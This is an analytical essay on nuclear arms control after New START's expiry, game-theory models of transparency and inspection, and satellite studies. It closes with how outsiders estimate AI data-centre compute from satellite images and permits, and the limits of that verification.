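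Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, also discuss reports that week of a private handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. The reported deal had no agreed definitions or verification, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* left open whether it existed. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, had told a Senate committee on 3 February that informal limits would still be useful. She did not want the United States to face a rapid Russian expansion at the same time as the Chinese one.

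DiNanno set out the official American position on 6 February. He called the treaty's old limits "no longer relevant" and said that the United States could now expand its forces "if directed by the President". His reasons were China's growing arsenal, Russia's short-range weapons and new Russian systems the treaty had not covered. He counted the data exchanges and inspections among the treaty's useful parts, and did not complain that Russia had stopped sending data.

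This makes it difficult to attribute any future American expansion to lost transparency. Part of the argument for expansion depends on what satellites revealed. DiNanno cited three Chinese silo fields that private researchers had found in commercial satellite pictures and that, he said, China still denied existed. The pictures showed a real build-up, which increased the pressure on the United States to build. Better information reduces that pressure only when it shows that a rival is doing less than people feared.

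Mark Schneider defended the American decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026). He argued that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so an extension would have bound only the United States. This is true of inspections and data exchanges, but less convincing for the treaty's limits, because the American government's own reports found Russia at or near them.

Both countries can deploy more warheads without building new missiles, because their existing missiles carry fewer than they could hold. *The Aftermath* estimates how many warheads they could add.

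| Where the extra weapons would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to about 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice, 800–900 at most | 200–300, perhaps more later |
| Bombers | up to 800 available | hundreds |

The United States has the warheads to do this. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that it had about 3,700 in its military stockpile at the expiry, about 1,770 of them deployed. Time is the tighter constraint. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks, but each submarine would have to return to port. Matt Korda told Fox News that a complete expansion would take either the United States or Russia about two years. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought Russia could add warheads faster than the United States. His colleague Nicole Grajewski pointed out that Russia is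 short of new missiles and bombers to carry the warheads, partly because the factories that build these missiles and bombers also supply the war in Ukraine.

The United States has prepared for a possible increase in its deployed nuclear forces. In July 2025, before the New START limits expired, Congress provided $62 million for work to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had disabled to comply with the treaty. The Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to make all its B-52s nuclear-capable again and to put several warheads on its ICBMs, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. These steps make an expansion easier but do not show that the government has decided on one. In August 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, had no information that the United States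 had exceeded the old limits. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had announced that it was exceeding them.

That silence is weak evidence of restraint. Ten months is less than half the time a full expansion would take, and the easiest increases to make are also the hardest to detect. Lewis expected American submarines to start leaving port with more warheads on board, and said Russia would not know. Washington would have similar trouble with Russian submarines. The loss of data has therefore made its own effects harder to detect. Outsiders can still check for new silos, bombers and submarines, but not for added warheads, which experts consider the most likely change.

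The Pentagon's new strategy review would give more weight to short-range nuclear weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). This is the clearest shift in American planning since the expiry, and it does not point towards a larger long-range force. NBC News reported that the review would also put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they land. A force with that task has to grow whenever the enemy adds missiles, so each new silo in a photograph becomes an argument for more American warheads. Dropping the task would weaken that argument, which is one of the main reasons for expansion. Members of Congress who support a larger force objected at once. The review had not been adopted when these reports appeared, and more short-range weapons could start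 a separate competition.

Diplomacy has so far produced no new limits. On 1 October Putin said he was ready to return to talks on strategic weapons, but Vedomosti reported that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals. According to The Korea Times, Putin acknowledged after the Shenzhen summit in November that its declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

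The remarks around the summit were more informative than the declaration. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any negotiation. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building, China asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has deployed fewer than that.

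## Models and statistical tests of transparency

In a formal model, an analyst can change what each side sees, keep everything else the same, and work out how both would behave. This is not possible with the historical record, but the answer depends on the model's assumptions. Statistical studies compare many pairs of countries, some with satellites and some without.

### A planner who fears a shortage

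Suppose a planner wants one launcher for every launcher his rival has, but does not know how many that is. If he thinks each missing launcher would harm his country nine times as much as each surplus one, he should keep buying until the chance that he will need the next launcher falls to one in ten. At that point, nine times the chance of needing it equals the chance of wasting it. He should therefore buy up to the 90th percentile of his belief, the number he is 90 per cent sure the rival's force does not exceed.

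Suppose a planner buys enough launchers to match the 90th percentile of his estimate of a rival's force. If the rival may have anything from 0 to 400 launchers, with every number equally likely, he buys 360. If satellites narrow the estimate to a range 50 launchers wide, the 90th percentile is only 20 above the midpoint of that range. Across all the possible cases the midpoint averages about 200, so he buys about 220 on average.

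| What the satellites show | Launchers he buys | Change from 360 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 45 | 315 fewer |
| 100–150 | 145 | 215 fewer |
| 200–250 | 245 | 115 fewer |
| 300–350 | 345 | 15 fewer |
| 350–400 | 395 | 35 more |

The satellites cut the planner's average surplus from 162 launchers to about 20. They also make him safer, because his average shortage falls from 2 launchers to about a quarter of one. But if the midpoint of the narrower range is above 340, he buys more launchers than he would have bought without them.

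The saving depends on him fearing a shortage more than a surplus. If he feared both equally, he would buy 200 on average with or without satellites. If he thought a surplus was nine times worse than a shortage, he would buy 40 without good information and about 180 on average with it. According to Garthoff, Cold War estimators feared a shortage more, so better information should have lowered their demands on average.

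The example leaves out the contractors and Congress that a real planner has to satisfy. Its planner needs to match only the rival's present force, while real planners buy to match the force the rival will have in several years. The example also assumes that the rival does not react to the planner's purchases and that the planner never considers using what he has learned to attack.

### Fear between governments that would rather not arm

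In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two governments that decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons, each acting on what it expects the other to do. Almost any government in the model would most like neither side to arm, but would rather arm than be the only one that doesn't. This is a simple version of the security dilemma. Each government knows its own inclination to arm but not its rival's, and there is a small chance that the rival would arm regardless.

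That small chance can be enough to make both sides arm. Suppose that 1 per cent of possible governments would always arm, and that each percentage point of risk that the other side will arm leads another 1.5 per cent to arm. A 1 per cent risk then raises the share that would arm to 2.5 per cent, and a 2.5 per cent risk raises it to 4.75. The next steps are about 8, 13, 21, 32, 49 and 75 per cent, and after one more, every government would arm. These are steps in each government's reasoning, so they take no time. If each point of risk added only half a percentage point, at least while the risk was low, the share could stop rising at 2 per cent.

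Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under certain conditions, both sides are certain to arm no matter how rare truly aggressive governments are. Neither side has to overestimate the other, so pressure to arm can arise without threat inflation. Photographs would help only indirectly, because each government is uncertain about the other's inclination to arm. A government that could see construction early enough to catch up would have less reason to arm on suspicion, but the model does not allow time to observe and respond.

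Talking can help in this model, even though a treaty is only talk that no court can enforce. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, whether or not it plans to arm itself. One would therefore expect every government to send the same reassuring message, which would give the other side no information.

Baliga and Sjöström use a model with three kinds of government to explain why this need not happen. A very tough government always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure the rival will. A fairly tough one wants to do whatever the rival does, so it has the most to gain from knowing what that will be. It therefore sends an aggressive message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the doubt about its decision. The other two send a conciliatory message, which leaves the rival's decision in doubt but makes it least likely to arm. If governments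 that always arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race can fall from certainty to almost zero.

This is only one possible outcome, since in the same model both governments may ignore everything they hear. Talk is also useless if striking first is so advantageous that a government would attack even a rival it expected to hold back, or if the danger comes from false alarms rather than doubts about motives. And a conciliatory message does not prove peaceful aims, because the toughest governments send it too. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit his navy to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's without intending to comply. They suggest that the test ban of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides, but these cases only illustrate the model and do not test it.

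### When doubt takes the place of weapons

Baliga and Sjöström (2008) use a second model, in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, to examine whether inspection always reduces arming. A small power decides whether to pay for an advanced weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. Inspectors can verify weapons but not motives, and there is a small chance that the small power's ruler is "crazy" and might share the weapons with terrorists. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks an unarmed state but not an armed one with a normal ruler.

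Suppose the small power thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it faces a dove, 40 per cent an opportunist and 10 per cent a hawk. If inspectors always report what they find, having weapons cuts the chance of attack from 50 per cent to 10, provided the big power does not conclude that only a crazy ruler would arm, so the small power has a strong reason to acquire them. If inspectors never come, the big power cannot base its decision on weapons it cannot see, so weapons help only in fighting off an attack. The small power then has less reason to buy them. Some opportunists also hold back because they are unsure whether it is armed, which Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt".

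The value of inspections depends mainly on the cost of the weapons. If the weapons are so expensive that the small power would not buy them even under inspection, doubt has no advantage for the big power. If the small power would arm under inspection but not under doubt, both countries can be better off without inspectors. An opportunistic big power prefers inspections if the small power is about equally likely to arm either way. Hawkish and dovish big powers always prefer doubt, because the inspectors' findings would not change their decision about whether to attack. The small power can also lose from doubt, since some opportunists will attack it even when it is armed.

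The result depends on two assumptions: the big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed state alone, and it can only choose whether or not to attack. Khrushchev's missile bluff fits part of this pattern, because he bought few SS-6s and relied on American uncertainty. But the United States responded by building more missiles, which the big power in the model cannot do. If it could, doubt would look less attractive.

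Oliker, Staerk and colleagues find that governments with nuclear weapons choose transparency or ambiguity according to the situation, mainly to serve deterrence and their disarmament commitments.

### Why no level of monitoring may work

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because of the transparency-security trade-off that the superpowers had encountered over coded telemetry. Arming is expensive, and two governments could in principle save money by agreeing on the outcome an arms race would produce. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do, because each could let the other inspect its arms.

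In their model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. The same steps repeat in every period:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, such as sanctions, an invasion or a build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. A costly action ends the game in conflict.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
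3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, in which case everyone learns of it.
4. If the investment fails, A still detects it with probability *τ*. This probability is higher if B is open. A never detects an investment that B did not make.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already assumes. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that it has an illegal programme, even if it does have one.

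In a deal, B promises not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. B must have too little to gain from cheating, which is the transparency condition:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

Here *S* is what the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict, and it is the most A can offer as a reward. The bracket on the left reflects that A withdraws the reward if B's investment succeeds, or if it fails and A detects it. The right side is the gain from cheating. *W* is what B expects once it is newly armed, *P* is what B would get as punishment, and *δ* discounts the future.

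The security condition applies when B is open. A can abandon the deal by attacking or out-arming B while it is exposed, and B can abandon it by closing its doors and starting to arm. The deal must give each side at least as much as it could get by leaving. If *A(τ)* is what A expects from a conflict with an open B, and *C* is what B expects with no deal, the condition is:

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

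The right-hand side is the value of the whole dispute over all periods. Greater openness makes the transparency condition easier to meet by raising *τ*, but can make the security condition harder to meet by raising *A(τ)*.

A hypothetical example shows how the two can conflict. Let *δ* be 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10. Without a deal, a conflict follows, from which A expects 6 and B expects 3. B would expect 9 if it were newly armed. Investing reduces B's payoff by 0.25 and succeeds one time in ten. A's own satellites and spies detect a failed attempt 5 per cent of the time. Openness raises that chance, but B loses whatever A gains in a conflict from the extra information.

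| | No trade-off | Mild trade-off | Severe trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain in a conflict from each extra 10 percentage points of detection | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest chance of detection that deters B from cheating | 25% | 27% | 49% |
| Highest chance of detection before someone abandons the deal | No limit | 73% | 19% |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | Yes | No |

With the severe trade-off, a few inspections would not reassure A, and enough to reassure A would leave B too exposed. The minimum in the second row rises because openness weakens B in a conflict, which gives B more to gain from new weapons.

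Coe and Vaynman find that when there is no trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and monitoring never needs to be perfect. If B cheats, A knows at once and is no worse off than it would be without an agreement. In their model, mistrust therefore prevents arms control only when inspection is also dangerous.

The danger of an inspection depends on what else the inspectors would see. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so verifying a ban on producing fissile material (the explosive material of a nuclear weapon) requires visits to only a few places. Verifying a ban on turning existing material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Inspections also reveal less new information about a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants than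 about one where the army runs the factories and the government hides the state of the economy.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. From 1991 the United States and the United Nations tried to make sure that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not do this alone, because Iraq had hidden much of its programme before and after the Gulf War. But inspections threatened Saddam Hussein personally. The United States was helping his domestic enemies, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. He slept in the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard.

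Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at such sites. Senior American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and by 2002 the intelligence agencies' belief that its weapons programmes continued was based almost entirely on presumption. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq's refusal of transparency had encouraged this threat inflation.

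Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he feared that doing so would embolden his enemies. Coe and Vaynman instead follow the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who finds no evidence for deterrence by doubt and ample evidence against it. If Saddam wanted his enemies to remain unsure, no inspection procedure could have satisfied both sides, but if he feared for his safety, inspectors who kept his other secrets might have satisfied both.

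Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off the war would not have happened. Their claim assumes Washington mainly wanted disarmament. But its support for coups suggests it also wanted Saddam gone, in which case proof of disarmament might not have prevented the war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new one. Limits on armies or air forces would have required inspections, because armies could grow quickly through conscription and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. The Allies had already carried out such inspections successfully in defeated Germany. But the British did not want inspectors at home because their stocks of war material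 had fallen dangerously low, and they worried that France would find out and stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

The British records are the best evidence for the theory, because officials at the time gave the danger of inspection as their reason. They also show that the danger can come from an ally. The naval treaties slowed the building of large warships until the mid-1930s. Political change in Germany and Japan then ended the treaties, although the ships were as visible as before.

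Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers failed to agree on a proposed missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded with SALT in 1972 because satellites had improved. But Corona satellites were already finding missile complexes in 1961. The Soviet Union was also far behind in ICBMs in 1964, so a freeze would have preserved the American lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union was ahead, which gave it another good reason to accept a limit it had refused eight years earlier.

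The second pair is the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors could visit factories working on stealth technology. In the second round, they asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The change in procedure reduced the danger, which supports the theory. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide incompetence. But Gorbachev wanted an agreement anyway, which may have made the risks look smaller to him.

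The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The cases are good evidence that governments often refused inspection for military reasons, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have reached agreements.

### Better sensors and better targets

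Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better sensors do not always make arms control easier, even if satellites made SALT possible. She asks of any new technology whether a country can use it without the other's consent, whether both sides can control what it records and prove that they have done so, and whether it also makes cheating easier to hide.

A better satellite can help verify a treaty, and its owner would be collecting the pictures with or without one. Sensors at a weapons plant may reveal more than inspectors need to know. Researchers have designed "information barriers", which let an inspector confirm that an object is a warhead without seeing its design. But the country under inspection also has to believe that the device records nothing else, and to prove this, the device's owner may have to reveal how it works. Vaynman weighs the benefits to verification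 against the risk of exposure for small satellites, drones, artificial intelligence and 3D printing, and is fairly pessimistic overall. Some of these tools would make verification more effective, but governments may refuse agreements that use them for fear of what else they would expose.

The kind of weapon matters as well. Political scientists have sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell each one's military uses from its civilian uses, and by how widespread each one is in the armed forces and the economy.

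| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military versions easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| Military versions hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, and they can discover more by accident when it has many uses. ICBMs were therefore well suited to observation from space. The researchers rated each technology using the same case studies in which they examined attempts to control it, so knowing the outcome may have affected some ratings.

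Some of the danger comes from the information a treaty needs. As Vaynman points out, a list of bases is also a list of targets, and no information barrier can separate the two. The United States used satellite pictures to choose nuclear targets in the 1960s. According to the Space Policy Institute's *SPI Professor Aaron Bateman Published in The International History Review* (2024), Bateman has used declassified documents to uncover how reconnaissance technology contributed to the American shift towards more flexible targeting late in the Cold War. This evidence shows that governments used better observation for targeting, but not how many Soviet missiles an attack could have destroyed.

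The age of a photograph matters more for targeting mobile missiles than for counting them at a base. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its position in a half-hour-old picture, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the picture is five minutes old, the area is about 35 square kilometres. Agreements can make pictures less useful for targeting, but still useful for counting, by delaying them, as Open Skies did by forbidding aircraft to transmit them in flight. But no treaty delays images from a country's own satellites, and a government whose missiles become easier to find has a reason to build more of them.

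### Satellites and serious disputes

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021) tests whether reconnaissance satellites are associated with peace by comparing pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Military disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the association was strongest when both did. "Significantly" here means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, which could still be small.

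Like Gaddis, Early and Gartzke argue that satellites make a surprise attack difficult. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they add that the attacker knows it is being watched. A country that expects warning also has less reason to strike first out of fear. This is a better explanation of why satellites would protect a target than of why an attacker with satellites would fight less, since the attacker can use them to plan an invasion. Early and Gartzke reply that everyone knows about this advantage, so weaker states tend to make concessions before a war starts.

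Until recently, only a few states had reconnaissance satellites, and they tended to be rich, powerful and technologically advanced. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had nuclear weapons first. If nuclear deterrence kept such states out of serious disputes with one another, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute this to satellites. Early and Gartzke still find that satellites are associated with fewer serious disputes after controlling for military and industrial power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But these controls cannot remove every difference, especially when so few states had satellites and serious disputes were rare. Satellites also spread during decades of other changes, including the end of the Cold War. Comparing the same pairs of states before and after one of them acquired satellites would be more convincing. However, a government may buy satellites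 because it expects trouble, which would distort that comparison too.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 happened in full view of commercial and government satellites. Shortly beforehand, Early and Gartzke noted in Good Authority that Russia could not hide its build-up, and suggested that the size of the force it would need without surprise might make Putin hesitate. They also wrote that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. After the invasion, they conceded in an article for 360info that a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. The war shows that a government may attack even when surprise is impossible, though one case does not disprove a tendency across thousands of pairs of states.

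Early and Gartzke measured disputes, not arms spending, so their result is weak evidence about whether satellites slow arms races. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war while building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Game theorists have argued that mediation can even lead rivals to arm more, because arming is less risky when a mediator makes a dispute less likely to end in war. The same could be true of satellites. To find out, researchers would have to compare military spending or weapons purchases before and after countries gained a clearer view of their rivals, and separate the effect of that clearer view from the effects of whatever led the countries to want satellites.

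## What outsiders can observe of AI projects

Long-range missiles were easy to count from space because their launch sites were large and had only one use. AI data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, are also large. But a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, and the building looks the same from above. Outsiders can estimate a developer's *compute*, the computing power it has for AI, fairly well, but they have much more trouble finding out what the developer does with it.

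### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the non-profit research institute measures data centres for its public database. Its researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, then look for them in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the electricity grid.

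The cooling equipment is the best guide to a data centre's size. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and AI chips sit so close together that the equipment that removes this heat usually has to stand outdoors. Researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans, then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Researchers estimated from these details that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A calculation from the water flow listed in a permit gives about 212 megawatts.

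Permits also cover buildings that do not exist yet. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application often lists each generator's capacity. But companies change their plans, some sites have backup for only part of their load, and not every local government publishes the documents.

Researchers estimate compute from power by dividing the power available to the computing equipment by the power each chip and its supporting hardware needs. They usually have to infer the type of chip from estimates of which companies own which chips. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

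Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure should therefore be between roughly 71 and 140, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

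Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and is one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives dates for the stages of its construction.

| Date | What researchers observed | Estimated power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 |
| September 2025 | 121 chillers; gas turbines nearby, not fully connected | 0 |
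| October 2025 | Turbines connected, batteries apparently complete | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | One large array of condensers finished, a second half built | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, power supply for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

The last column relies heavily on a document that SpaceX filed for its sale of shares. The filing gave the power of the chips' servers, which came to about 830 megawatts by June 2026. Adding 14 per cent for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts. The visible equipment suggested a total about 10 per cent lower, which was close enough to make the company's figure credible.

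Analysts can use the same method on a rival's territory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia that the Chinese company Huawei fills with its own Ascend chips. Researchers judged that the first building was running in June 2025 partly because some of its cooling fans left coloured traces in the satellite image, a sign that they were turning. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts. That is 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less computing for each unit of electricity. Comparing the two sites by power alone would overstate Horinger's relative compute by a factor of about two and a half.

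Guesses about which chips a site holds can be wrong even when the estimate of its power is steady. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimated compute of another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while the estimate of its power barely changed, from 199 megawatts to 197. The researchers had assumed that the site held about 100,000 of one advanced Huawei chip, and now assumed a mixture of four types.

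### Looking for undeclared sites

A project the size of Colossus 2 would be hard to keep secret. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points to the outdoor cooling equipment and the thousands of construction workers from several organisations. It therefore rejects the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

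Smaller sites are harder to find. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because the database concentrates on the United States and generally leaves out centres that opened before 2024 or will use less than about 100 megawatts. A site's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that the site does not exist.

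In 1961 analysts could estimate their chance of having missed a Soviet missile site because they knew which ground they had searched. Epoch AI's 46 per cent is a share of the world's chips, not of the ground searched. Its researchers find most sites through announcements or reports and are much less likely to have checked places that nobody has mentioned, so they cannot calculate the chance of having missed a site in the same way.

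Analysts can also compare the number of chips manufactured with the number they have located. For Chinese chips, however, they have to estimate production too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates production at 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts a national total and expresses the hope that the US government secretly has a credible one.

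Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other ways of checking for undeclared compute. Outsiders also struggle to check one another's work. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

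### What happens inside the buildings

A data centre's owner may not be its main user. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, has used Colossus 2 since June 2026, so counting the whole site as SpaceXAI's would overestimate that company. In October 2026 Epoch AI listed Meta as the owner of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids and ByteDance as the owner of those at a site in Inner Mongolia, but marked both attributions as speculative. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds that a site does not always run at full capacity and may divide its chips among many tasks.

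Outsiders may not know which chips a company used to train even a well-known model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* uses technical papers, supply-chain data and a leaked transcript to assess what Chinese companies could have trained on domestic chips. It examines, among others, a claim that the company Meituan trained a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 50,000 domestic chips.

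Better methods can raise capability without any new building. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Photographs of data centres would not have given warning of this change. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the change had nothing to do with the size of the models.

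A developer can also copy a rival's progress through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises this as a possible explanation for the results of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Distillation can bring a developer closer to its rival with less compute, so counting its chips would make it look further behind than it is. Theft of a finished model could mislead observers even more, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

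Some capable systems exist for weeks or months before the public can use them, and others are never released. OpenAI had such systems in 2026, and a satellite would have detected none of them. Reuters reported that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of cyberattack ability. Selected customers got access in September. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026).

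This secrecy also affects comparisons between countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared only publicly released models when it measured the American lead over China. The real lead is larger than the measured one if American developers hold their best models back for longer than Chinese developers do, and smaller if the reverse is true.

### How much warning each stage gives

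The National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 treated 18 months as a fast schedule for activating a missile site. It judged that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but only if it began a major building programme within the next year. The agencies expected to detect such a programme.

Outsiders get similar warning of new data centres. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The first building at Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to operation. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to start using in late 2027 or early 2028. The plan became public more than a year before that date.

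Outsiders can get much less notice when a company already has a building. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to its first working chips in less than eight months. The final stage also happens indoors, where workers install and connect the equipment. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between the completion of a roof and first operation.

| Step | Time | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Activating a Soviet missile site, as estimated in 1961 | About two years, or 18 months on a fast schedule | Construction |
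| Building a very large data centre | Just over a year to about 3.6 years | Construction |
| Expanding Colossus 2 from 239 to 946 MW | Eight months | New cooling and power equipment |
| Training a large model | Weeks to months | Very little |
| Gaining eight points on Epoch AI's capabilities index | About seven months at the recent rate | The result, if the developer releases it |

A larger site can train a model faster. xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, used about 500 trillion trillion operations to train its 2025 model Grok 4. At its estimated peak speed, Colossus 2 can perform 2.2 billion trillion operations a second. If its chips averaged 30 per cent of that speed, the whole site could train Grok 4 again in about nine days. Newer models need more computing, but an observer who saw the site being built would see no further sign when training began.

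Eight points on the capabilities index is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. Individual jumps can come faster. On a separate scale, where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task, CAISI rated GPT-5.5 about 260 points above Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which makes its odds about four times as high. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about three months before CAISI published the comparison on 1 May 2026.

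Short-term construction forecasts have been fairly accurate. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, to reach about 820,000 H100-equivalents that month, but it did not record this until October. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million on 1 July and later dated this to mid-June. Longer-term forecasts are less reliable. In October Epoch AI cut its projection for the completed Cedar Rapids site by 39 per cent. These errors are still small compared with those in the American missile forecasts of 1960.

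### Rivals overestimated and underestimated

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that American policymakers once counted on a wide AI lead over China as a strategic buffer. According to Stanford University's AI Index, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, so anyone still relying on that buffer had underestimated China.

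Some later judgements made China look closer than other tests did. In April 2026 the AI Index reported that the performance gap had "effectively closed", and in August *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rated Chinese models at parity with those of the G7 countries and their partners. On Epoch AI's index, however, every model to set a record since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

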